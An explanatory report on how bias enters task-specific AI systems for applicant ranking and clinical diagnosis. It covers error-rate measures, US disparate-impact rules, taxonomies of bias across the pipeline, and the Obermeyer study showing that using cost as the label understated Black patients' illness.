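# Sources of Bias in Task-Specific AI: Applicant Ranking and Clinical Diagnosis

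## What does it mean to say that a hiring or diagnostic system is biased?

A task-specific AI system is a computer program that does one defined job, such as ranking applicants for a vacancy or marking chest X-rays that may show pneumonia. Such a system is biased, in the sense that matters to the people it assesses, when it systematically treats or serves groups differently in a way that unfairly disadvantages one of them. Examples include a ranking program that keeps placing capable women below equally capable men and a diagnostic program that misses a disease more often in Black patients than in white patients.

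The other broad kind is general-purpose AI, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) defined as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots are the familiar example. Whether a system is task-specific depends on how it is used as much as on how it is built. If a company gives a chatbot's underlying model fixed instructions to score every CV from 1 to 10, it has set up a task-specific system, and anyone with access can test it as one. The two kinds have overlapped less in medicine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, and apparently none of them used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

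Most of that growth is recent. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 331 authorisations in 2025, compared with an average of two a year before 2016. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. Their count includes updated versions of older products, and they warn that "authorization is not adoption". In a 2024 national survey, 71% of the American hospitals that responded reported using predictive AI with their electronic health records, but only about half of the hospitals responded, and the figure includes scheduling and billing tools as well as clinical ones. Much less is known about the use of hiring software. No US regulator authorises it before it goes on sale, so there is no official register to count from.

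### From a question to a decision

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine two colleagues who are each working on a system. One is a medical researcher who wants to detect heart attacks. The other has to hire laboratory technicians and wants a program to predict which candidates are suitable.

The medical researcher and her colleague each start from a *target*, the thing they want to know, such as whether a patient is having a heart attack or whether an applicant would do the job well. No database holds the target itself, so the developer (the person or organisation that builds the system) has to use a *label*, a recorded value that the program will learn to predict. The medical researcher uses the heart attacks noted in past patients' records, and her colleague uses the ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. Both labels are *proxies*,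 measurable quantities that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. A proxy can be poor, for example when a patient has a heart attack that no doctor records.

The program makes its prediction from *features*, which are pieces of information about each case. For an applicant these might be years of experience, qualifications and the words of the CV; for a patient they might be age, blood results or the pixels of a scan. In *training*, the developer runs the program over many past cases for which both features and label are known, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its predictions as close to the labels as it can, usually on average over all the cases. The developer keeps some cases back to test the program on people whose records were not used in training. In Suresh and Guttag's loan-approval example, a team with 1,000 records trains on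 600, uses 100 to choose between versions, and saves 300 for the final test.

The finished program gives each new person a *score*, often a number between 0 and 1. The scores have good *calibration* if about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive, and likewise for other scores and in every group. Using scores to make decisions also requires a *threshold*, the cut-off above which the system recommends an applicant or flags a patient. Ranking systems have thresholds too, even when nobody sets one on purpose. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, the fiftieth applicant's score is the threshold for that vacancy.

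The last step belongs to the *deployer*, the employer or hospital that uses the system on people. A radiologist looks at the flagged scan and makes a diagnosis, or a recruiter decides whom to invite. A hospital may have a doctor read every scan, flagged or not, while a recruiter may never look at the applicant ranked 400th. The whole sequence, from stating the problem to daily use and monitoring, is the *pipeline*, and bias can enter at any point.

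### Two senses of the word

Statisticians had the word "bias" first, and they mean something narrower by it. The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average value, over many repetitions, and the truth:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased in this sense, but it isn't unfair to anyone. Suresh and Guttag concede that the term "bias" is "heavily overloaded" and say they keep it mainly because earlier work used it.

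A system can be biased in either sense without being biased in the other. Suppose a diagnostic program overstates every patient's risk by five percentage points. It is statistically biased, but the hospital can raise the treatment threshold by five points and give every patient the same treatment they would have received with accurate estimates. Now suppose the program overstates men's risk by five points and understates women's by five, and the hospital assesses equal numbers of each. The average error is zero, but women with the disease fall below the threshold more often than they should. A hiring program can also disadvantage women even if it predicts its label perfectly for both women and men, when the label is a set of ratings from managers who marked women down.

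A difference between groups is not necessarily unfair, because groups often differ in their *base rate*, the share of people who truly have the condition or quality in question. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a good detector will flag far more women, which is not unfair to men. It would be unfair if the detector missed a larger share of the men who have the disease than of the women who have it. Judging a gap therefore requires considering what causes it and whether people with the same need or ability fare equally well. People can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether the gap is unfair.

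Unfairness also takes more than one form. Suresh and Guttag borrow a distinction from Barocas and colleagues between *allocative* harm, where a system withholds opportunities or resources from some people, and *representational* harm, where it stigmatises or stereotypes them. An applicant denied an interview and a patient denied treatment have both suffered allocative harm. Suresh and Guttag's example of representational harm is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from large collections of text to encode the meanings of words. "Nurse" tends to lie close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. That association does not deny anyone a job by itself, but a CV-ranking program that relies on it might, so representational harm can lead to allocative harm. Allocative harm gets most of the attention, partly because people can measure it.

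### Counting the errors

A small table is enough for the measurement. In this invented example, an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and somebody knows which applicants would do the job well, though no real employer could know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Would do the job well** | **40** | **40** |
| Recommended | 36 | 24 |
| Rejected | 4 | 16 |
| **Would not do the job well** | **60** | **60** |
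| Recommended | 12 | 6 |
| Rejected | 48 | 54 |
| **All recommended** | **48** | **30** |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the system recommends. If it recommends 48 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, their selection rates are 48% and 30%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B, it is 0.30 / 0.48, or about 0.63.

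The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the quality in question whom the system misses. The system rejects 4 of the 40 good candidates in group A (10%) and 16 of the 40 in group B (40%), so a good candidate from group B is four times as likely to be rejected. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the quality whom the system picks. It is 12 of 60 in group A (20%) and 6 of 60 in group B (10%). The base rate is 40% in both groups, so a difference in ability cannot explain why group B does worse.

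The same table can describe patients if the first 40 people in each group have a disease and "recommended" means "flagged for treatment". The false negative rate is then called the *underdiagnosis rate*. In group B, 16 ill people go home without care, compared with 4 in group A. However, only 6 healthy people in group B have needless follow-up tests, compared with 12 in group A. Few people would accept more missed diagnoses in exchange for fewer needless tests when the disease is dangerous and the follow-up test is safe.

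In diagnosis, the more harmful error is usually a missed disease. The patient and the hospital both want to avoid it, and a hospital will often set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. In hiring, the error that harms applicants most is the rejection of a good candidate, but here employers and applicants have different interests. Suresh and Guttag note that loan applicants worry about false negatives, while lenders may care more about false positives, meaning borrowers who fail to repay. Similarly, a bad hire is visible and expensive to an employer, but the employer never finds out that it turned away a good candidate. An employer who looks only at its visible mistakes therefore has a reason to set the threshold high, which harms the good candidates it rejects.

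(The names of the errors depend on what the system looks for. Had the employer built a program to detect *unsuitable* applicants, the 16 good candidates in group B would count as false positives. It is safer to ask which people the error hurts than to go by the name.)

Selection rates and error rates can also give conflicting evidence of bias. Suppose that the system recommended 16 of the 60 unsuitable applicants in group B instead of 6. Group B's selection rate would rise to 40% and its impact ratio to 0.83, which would look much fairer, but the system would still fail to recommend the same 16 good candidates. Or suppose that only 20 of the 100 applicants in group B could do the job well, and that the system made errors at group A's rates in both groups. It would then recommend 18 good candidates and 16 unsuitable ones from group B, for a total of 34 and an impact ratio of 0.71. The selection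 gap would look unfair, although a good candidate would have the same chance of being recommended in either group.

### The four-fifths rule

American employment regulators have long used the impact ratio as a warning sign. Under guidelines dating from 1978 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Group B's ratio of 0.63 is well below this threshold of 0.8. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group; other laws cover age and disability.

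Four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.8. Agencies may disregard a gap based on such small numbers. Selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes. But with 10,000 applicants in each group, the gap is 800 people, far more than chance would produce, and agencies may still treat it as adverse impact if it also matters in practice. Agencies normally look at the selection process as a whole. If the final result shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine each component, so a ranking program that screens out one group could go undetected when later interviews make up the difference.

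The rule would be a poor test of a diagnostic system. If a disease is twice as common in one group as in another, a program that flags equal shares of both is probably missing cases in the first group or raising false alarms in the second.

In hiring, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory under the guidelines unless the employer has *validated* it, for instance by showing that its scores correlate with important elements of job performance. If two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements might apply to AI selection tools, but it no longer represents current policy.

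The guidelines are now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that they rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that deals with employment. The department argued that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes whatever their intent. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. The person bringing the claim must prove that the specific practice caused the gap in selection rates, and must name an alternative that would work equally well for the employer with less unequal results. Formally, neither side treats such a gap as proof of unfairness, but they disagree about how much an employer must do to explain it.

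According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the statute in place, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over a hiring system with unequal results. Employers would still have to defend such a system, but without the federal guidelines that had set out how to do so.

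## At which stages can bias enter?

In Suresh and Guttag's invented story, a medical researcher notices that her program for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women than in men. She guesses that her data contains too few women who had heart attacks, adds more of their records, and trains the program again. Its performance for women improves. Her colleague's program for hiring laboratory technicians is much less likely to rate a woman as suitable than to rate a man as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but this makes no difference.

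The detector lacked examples, and the new records supplied them. The hiring program's labels were ratings from people who had marked women down, so every new record came with the same markdown. Some invented numbers show why volume doesn't help. Suppose raters score candidates out of 10, give women one point less than equally good men, and scatter around that level by about two points. A program that estimates the quality of a certain kind of female candidate from n such ratings will arrive at roughly

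estimate = true quality − 1 ± 2/√n

The chance error is about 0.4 points with 25 records and about 0.04 with 2,500. The extra data reduces this error but does not restore the missing point, so the program makes the same mistake more consistently.

Deleting gender from CVs may not prevent bias, because other details can reveal an applicant's gender. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that if an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, a program trained on its decisions may learn to reject women.

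Suresh and Guttag use the two cases to argue that "the data is biased" is too vague to act on. They identify seven possible sources of harm in the pipeline and call each one a bias.

### Before training starts

*Historical bias* can arise even when the data is complete and accurate, because the world it describes is unfair. Austria's public employment service used a program to score job seekers on their employment prospects. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports that the program systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. The scores may well have been accurate. If employers are reluctant to hire disabled people, a disabled person's prospects are worse, and a program that predicts this correctly can add to the disadvantage.

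Pain treatment is a clinical example. In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) cite evidence that women in pain get less effective relief and fewer opioid prescriptions than men, but more antidepressants and referrals to mental health services. A program that learned to recommend treatment from those prescriptions would repeat this pattern even if the records were flawless.

*Representation bias* arises when the data contains too few people from some group for the system to work well on them. Barocas and Selbst point out that an employer that has discriminated in the past will have few successful employees from the groups it turned away, so a program trained on its records can learn little about them. In the Spanish project, most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there, and one study drew its patients from a private hospital. Even a sample that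 matches the population exactly can contain too few people from a small group. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. In 1,000 records that is 50 people, and the program will probably be less reliable for them than for everyone else.

*Measurement bias* arises when features or labels are poor proxies, or when people record them differently for different groups. The technicians' ratings are one example. Another is a count of factory workers' errors, if managers watch one site more closely and so find more mistakes there. A clinical example is the Spanish study of hearing loss. The researchers recorded people's occupations, which matter because noisy work damages hearing, but the standard list had no entry for homemakers. When they added one, it applied to 35% of the women and none of the men.

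### One rule for different groups

*Aggregation bias* arises when a program applies a single rule to groups for whom the same features mean different things. The developer has assumed, often without noticing, that the relationship between features and label is the same for everybody:

P(label | features, group A) = P(label | features, group B)

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with HbA1c, a diabetes test that measures how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in a person's blood. People of different ancestry can have somewhat different readings at the same average blood sugar. Suppose, to take invented figures, that readings in group B run 0.4 points too high, and that a program has to correct them without knowing who belongs to which group. The right correction is zero for group A and 0.4 for group B. A program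 that minimises its average squared error will settle on a compromise. If readings are spread alike in both groups, the compromise is

correction = 0.4 × group B's share of the patients

If group B makes up 10% of the patients, the program subtracts 0.04, so its estimates are almost right for group A and 0.36 too high for group B. If the groups are equal in size, it subtracts 0.2 and is wrong by 0.2 for everyone. Suresh and Guttag describe both results, a program that fits the dominant group and one that is not ideal for any group.

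Collecting more data on group B would only spread the error more evenly between the groups. The rule has to vary, which means giving the program each patient's group or some measurement that accounts for the difference. Suresh and Guttag also suggest training linked models for the different groups, or transforming the data until the relationship is the same in all of them. They warn that methods designed to make predictions independent of group membership probably won't work here, although such methods sound fairer.

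Medicine is especially prone to this problem because similar underlying conditions can cause different symptoms in men and women and worsen at different speeds. Men are about twice as likely as women to develop Parkinson's disease, according to research cited by Arias-Duart and colleagues, but the disease tends to progress faster in women. A single rule for predicting its course, fitted mostly to men, would probably underestimate how fast it progresses in women. The heart-attack detector could have had the same problem. More records of women helped, presumably because the program was flexible enough to learn a second pattern of symptoms. A more rigid program would have averaged the two patterns, and the researcher's results would have been as disappointing as her colleague's.

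For hiring, Barocas and Selbst describe an employer with a few excellent older workers, whose credentials and backgrounds differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. A program trained on all of them is unlikely to value what distinguishes the older workers. A missing degree, say, might be informative about a 25-year-old and tell an employer almost nothing about someone of 60. (The older workers are also few in number, so this is representation bias as well.)

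Using facts such as sex or age to correct a bias is harder in hiring than in medicine. A doctor can usually enter a patient's sex or age without objection, while the law often restricts how an employer may use the same facts. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, call such a situation a "forced choice" between breaching a legal standard by using the protected information and making less accurate predictions by ignoring it.

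### What the training procedure rewards

*Learning bias* arises when the developer's choices about training widen the gap in performance between groups. The most important choice is usually the objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. If it is the average error over all cases, then with two groups

average error = (share of A × error in A) + (share of B × error in B)

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the cases and group B the rest, and a developer must choose between two versions of a program. The first makes errors on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, for an average of 12%. The second makes errors on 13% of group A and 14% of group B, for an average of 13.1%. A developer who picks the lower average would choose the first version, despite its much higher error rate on group B. If the developer counted the groups equally, the averages on the same data would be 20% and 13.5%,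 and the developer would choose the second.

Suresh and Guttag's evidence comes from two techniques that developers adopt for other reasons, differential privacy and pruning. Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much a program can reveal about any individual in its data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that it also reduces the influence of under-represented examples, and that the program does worse on them than one trained normally. Pruning removes parts of a program to make it smaller. Hooker and colleagues found in 2020 that it can widen the performance gap for people with uncommon attributes, because a program with limited room keeps what it has learned about the most frequent features.

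A hospital might use private training to protect its patients' records, and a vendor might shrink a CV-scoring program to process thousands of applications cheaply. But Suresh and Guttag cite no experiment from medicine or hiring, so we can only guess how large the effect is there.

Whether learning bias is a separate source is also debatable. If the two groups in the example were equal in size, the ordinary and equal-weight averages would be the same, and the problem would disappear. Suresh and Guttag concede that more balanced data could help prevent it. But a developer who can't get more data can still change the objective immediately, which seems reason enough to keep the category.

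### Testing and use

*Evaluation bias* arises when the test data does not resemble the people whom the system will assess, or when the developer reports a figure that hides a failure. Suresh and Guttag give the example of software that analyses faces. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience, a common benchmark (a dataset on which developers compare their systems). A program that misclassified half of those women and made no other mistakes would still be 96.3% accurate. Similarly, a diagnostic program tested only on a city hospital's patients, or a hiring program tested only on one employer's mostly young applicants, could score well and still fail for other people.

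*Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a system was built to solve and the way people use it. Danks and London imagine a rural clinic using a hospital program that was designed for a research centre's resources. In hiring, an employer might decide whom to promote using a program that predicts which applicants will stay for a year. Suresh and Guttag also include cases where a doctor or recruiter trusts a score too much, or notices only the scores that confirm an existing opinion.

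### Other ways of dividing it up

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published one of the earliest schemes, which has three categories. *Preexisting* bias comes from society, *technical* bias from the limits of hardware and software, and *emergent* bias from use after the design is finished. One of their examples of technical bias is a supposedly random selection that favours names at one end of a list.

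Barocas and Selbst set out their scheme for the EEOC and then, at greater length, in a law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). In their scheme, bias can enter when an employer defines a "good" employee and when it collects examples. The employer's records may also lack the detail, or *granularity*, needed to judge some groups accurately, as when a university's reputation stands in for skill. Some useful features will also be *proxies* for race or sex. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that distance between home and work was one of its best predictors, but dropped it because neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Finally, an employer could use these steps to hide deliberate discrimination, which Barocas and Selbst call *masking* and worry about less.

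Their most useful distinction is between programs that are "not good enough" and programs that are "too good". A program trained on prejudiced ratings is not good enough because it is inaccurate, and an employer could in principle fix it by making it more accurate. Evolv's distance feature is an example of "too good", since it was accurate and removing it presumably cost some predictive power. Suresh and Guttag's term "historical bias" covers many of the same cases as "too good", but the older phrase makes it clearer that better prediction would not fix the problem.

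Danks and London, writing about autonomous systems, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same program can meet one standard and fail another. Danks and London also describe cases where a developer might deliberately train on unrepresentative data so that a program for allocating healthcare does not preserve an unjust status quo. Two of their five sources of bias arise when a system is used. *Transfer context* bias comes from using a system outside its intended setting, and *interpretation* bias comes from misunderstanding its output.

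*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts biases by origin instead of by stage. It distinguishes *systemic* biases, which come from the rules and habits of institutions; *statistical* biases, which come from unrepresentative data and modelling errors; and *human* biases in how people think. All three can occur at any stage. Systemic bias need not involve prejudice, because it can arise when most people follow the existing rules.

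Recent schemes mostly rearrange Suresh and Guttag's. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* keeps four of their seven categories for healthcare. Darapaneni and colleagues expand the list to nine, including *feedback* bias, where a system's decisions shape the data that later systems learn from. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) traces each bias from its source, through its mechanism, to the resulting type and the stage where it appears. Arias-Duart and colleagues compared nine papers and found broad agreement on three stages: data, model development and implementation. Five of the nine add an earlier stage for formulating the problem, and two add monitoring after release.

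The table places each category under the stage where it mainly belongs. Data selection here includes the choice of target, people, features and labels. Calibration covers the steps that turn data into a score and set a threshold, oversight covers testing and human review, and deployment covers use in a new place or for a new purpose. The categories match these stages only roughly, especially those from NIST.

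| Scheme | Data selection | Calibration | Oversight | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | preexisting | technical | – | emergent |
| Barocas and Selbst | problem definition, examples, granularity, proxies | – | – | – |
| Danks and London | training data, algorithmic focus (which information the program uses) | algorithmic processing | interpretation | transfer context |
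| Suresh and Guttag | historical, representation, measurement | aggregation, learning | evaluation, deployment (misused scores) | deployment (changed use) |
| Schwartz and colleagues | systemic, statistical | statistical | human | systemic, human |
| *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* | representation, measurement | aggregation | – | deployment |
| Darapaneni and colleagues | as Suresh and Guttag | as Suresh and Guttag | as Suresh and Guttag | as Suresh and Guttag, plus feedback |
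| Arias-Duart and colleagues (stages) | problem formulation, data | model development | monitoring | deployment |

None of the categories in the calibration column is specifically about the threshold. Suresh and Guttag mention the threshold as a step in the pipeline but attach no bias to it. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Dignum and Bensch include a bias that does concern the threshold, which they call *uncertainty bias*. Some systems act on a prediction only when its confidence is high enough, and confidence is usually lower for groups with little data. A lender's program may therefore reject applicants it has classified as acceptable.

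### Overlaps and disputed names

Most real cases fit more than one category. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Having too few darker-skinned patients in the data can compound errors in the measurement itself. The Austrian scores could be a case of historical bias or of deployment bias. The same scores would have worked in favour of people with the poorest prospects if the employment service had given them the most help.

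Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories overlap, and reply that separating them still makes each problem easier to tackle. Their formal version of the pipeline supports this. They treat it as a chain of functions:

true qualities → sampling (s) → measurement (r for features, t for labels) → learned rule (f) → decision (h)

Another function, k, computes the test results. Historical bias lies in the true qualities, representation bias mostly in s, measurement bias in r and t, aggregation and learning bias in f, evaluation bias in k and its test data, and deployment bias in h. The hiring developer changed s, but his problem was in t. A single harm can involve several functions, as with the oximeter, but fixing one doesn't change the others.

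The reply works less well where the category depends on what somebody intended. Danks and London acknowledge "a fine line" between bad training data and use in the wrong context. Suppose a developer trains a diagnostic program on data from one city. If the developer sells it for use nationwide, the data was inadequate. If the developer sells it for that city only and a hospital elsewhere buys it, the use was inappropriate. The program and the patients it fails may be the same in both cases, but the developer is to blame in the first and the deployer in the second, so both have a motive to argue about the label.

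The terminology is also inconsistent. Dignum and Bensch use "learning bias" for the assumptions that any program needs in order to generalise from examples, such as an assumption that risk rises steadily with age. Learning bias in this sense cannot be eliminated. Suresh and Guttag use the term for something close to what *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms, lists as "algorithmic bias". Danks and London apply that phrase to the whole subject. "Measurement bias" can mean a faulty instrument or a badly chosen label. NIST's "systemic", Suresh and Guttag's "historical" and Friedman and Nissenbaum's "preexisting" overlap heavily. Anyone comparing two audits has to read the definitions, because the same term may refer to different faults.

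### Does a list of stages hide the institutions behind it?

Schwartz and colleagues argue that efforts to deal with bias concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook institutional causes. They say organisations default to technical fixes, partly out of a belief that the right code can solve any problem, and give little attention to the earlier questions of whether to use AI at all and who gets to decide. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) likewise concludes that people have a duty to remedy the societal origins of bias as well as the software.

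Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a different reason not to blame the data. He argues that inequality in networks can emerge from the pattern of connections combined with what the system optimises. If a professional networking site recommended candidates to recruiters according to how well connected they were, people with few contacts would get fewer views and so gain fewer contacts, even if every profile were accurate.

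Suresh and Guttag agree with part of this. They too object to the term "biased data", because it treats data as a fixed object, cut off from the people and choices that produced it. They write that recognising historical bias requires knowing how oppression has worked in the field concerned, and that tracing a harm to its source may show that it is better not to deploy the system. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) offers a further defence, arguing that stating a problem formally forces people to make their beliefs, values and goals explicit. If an employer has to write down what "good" means, critics can dispute the definition. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) go further, arguing that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove, provided that the law requires suitable records. It is hard to establish why a human recruiter hires fewer women, whereas an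 investigator could examine a program's label, features and training data one at a time.

These replies show that a list of stages can include institutional causes, but the little evidence here suggests that people who use such lists often don't look for them. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 papers, recorded where in the pipeline each paper discussed bias or clinical usefulness. Data collection came up in 107 papers, the choice of problem and research design in 60, the definition of the outcome in 45, and the period after deployment in 31. Only five papers discussed all four of these steps as well as model development, the fifth step the review considered. The counts combine bias with usefulness and cover a single specialty, but they fit NIST's complaint, since researchers wrote most about the data and much less about what they had chosen to predict.

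## How does the choice of what to predict create bias?

Someone must choose the label before training starts, and that choice can disadvantage a group even if every later step is done well. Developers usually measure a program's accuracy against the label because they have no record of the target. If the label understates the target for one group, a program that predicts the label perfectly will also understate the target for that group.

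Suppose a hospital has a few extra nurses for patients with several long-term illnesses and wants to offer their help to the sickest. It doesn't know how ill each patient will be next year, but it has everyone's bills, so it uses a program that predicts cost. Patients in group A cost $1,000 a year per condition. Patients in group B are just as ill but find it harder to get appointments, so they cost $700 per condition. The hospital offers a nurse to anyone with a predicted cost of $3,500 or more (in bold).

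| Conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,000 | $2,100 |
| 4 | **$4,000** | $2,800 |
| 5 | **$5,000** | **$3,500** |

A group A patient with four conditions gets a nurse, while a group B patient needs five conditions to get one. The program's cost predictions are already correct, so a more accurate version would change nothing. Moving the cut-off wouldn't solve the problem either. At $2,800, the hospital would accept group B patients with four conditions, but also group A patients with three. Hiding each patient's group from the program wouldn't help, because earlier bills already reflect the difference in spending.

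The hospital could narrow this gap by examining its patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that are measurable in principle but hard to measure in practice, such as detailed health needs. Illness is mostly the second kind. Whether a rejected applicant would have done a job well is much closer to the first, which makes label problems in hiring harder to prove and fix.

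### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The invented hospital is a simplified version of a real case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that selects patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type assessed about 200 million Americans a year. Outside researchers can seldom examine how a commercial product works, but this team had the program's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later bills and medical records.

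The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, and predicted each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically put forward for enrolment anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

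At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in the risk of death, according to long-term research cited by Obermeyer and colleagues.

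When they checked the scores against cost, the bias almost disappeared. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The program was therefore roughly calibrated for its label and badly calibrated for the thing that mattered:

E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, White]

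Both lines can be true because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients cost 12% more but had 58% more active illnesses. Dividing average cost by average number of illnesses gives about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. This measure is crude because people without chronic illnesses have bills too, but the ratio happens to be about 0.7, as in the invented hospital.

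Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care, and that discrimination and mistrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

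Developers had sensible reasons to use cost as the label. Hospitals run these care management programmes partly to save money, insurers already hold good cost data, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used prediction programs by how well they predicted cost. But the real target was how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Hospitals assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and developers then assumed that the sickest would cost most, so the label was two steps away from the target. The case for total cost is weaker still because care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that end in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

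### What a different label achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. None used race. The table describes the patients each program placed at or above the 97th percentile. For comparison, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample (counting each patient once for every year observed).

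| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also found more illness among the same number of people, but missed some of the most expensive patients. For a hospital that wants to help the sick, the new program is better by the hospital's own standard, and it is fairer without being less accurate.

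The study's best-known figure is larger: without the bias, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly swapped a White patient above the threshold for a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swaps relied on how ill people actually turned out to be, which no program can know in advance. They also moved only Black patients in, although some White patients below the threshold must have been sicker than others above it. The 46.5% therefore measures how large the gap was, and the 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing the label.

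The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then built a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the program. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Both experiments show who would have been selected, which supports the claim that a better label removes most of this bias in selection. They did not follow patients to see whether the newly selected ones became healthier, so the effect on health can only be inferred.

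### The cost predictors after 2019

Within days of the study, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the program under the name Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The reply was accurate but did not address how hospitals used the score.

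It isn't clear what happened to the corrected version. Ziad Obermeyer told a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026) that he had worked unpaid with the company's engineers to rebuild the program, but did not know whether the company was now selling the new version or the old one. He believed hospitals and insurers were still using cost predictors of this kind, and said none of the companies had publicly disavowed them. Obermeyer knows the industry, but nobody presented a count. When the committee's chairman suggested that 100 million patients were still affected, Obermeyer repeated his belief that the programs were in use but did not confirm the number.

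Misleading product descriptions are part of the problem. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer complained that many developers describe a cost prediction as a prediction of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public insurance programmes should pay only for software whose developers state exactly what it predicts, and that independent evaluators should then test it on new data. A hospital might hesitate to use a score as a measure of need if it were labelled "predicted spending".

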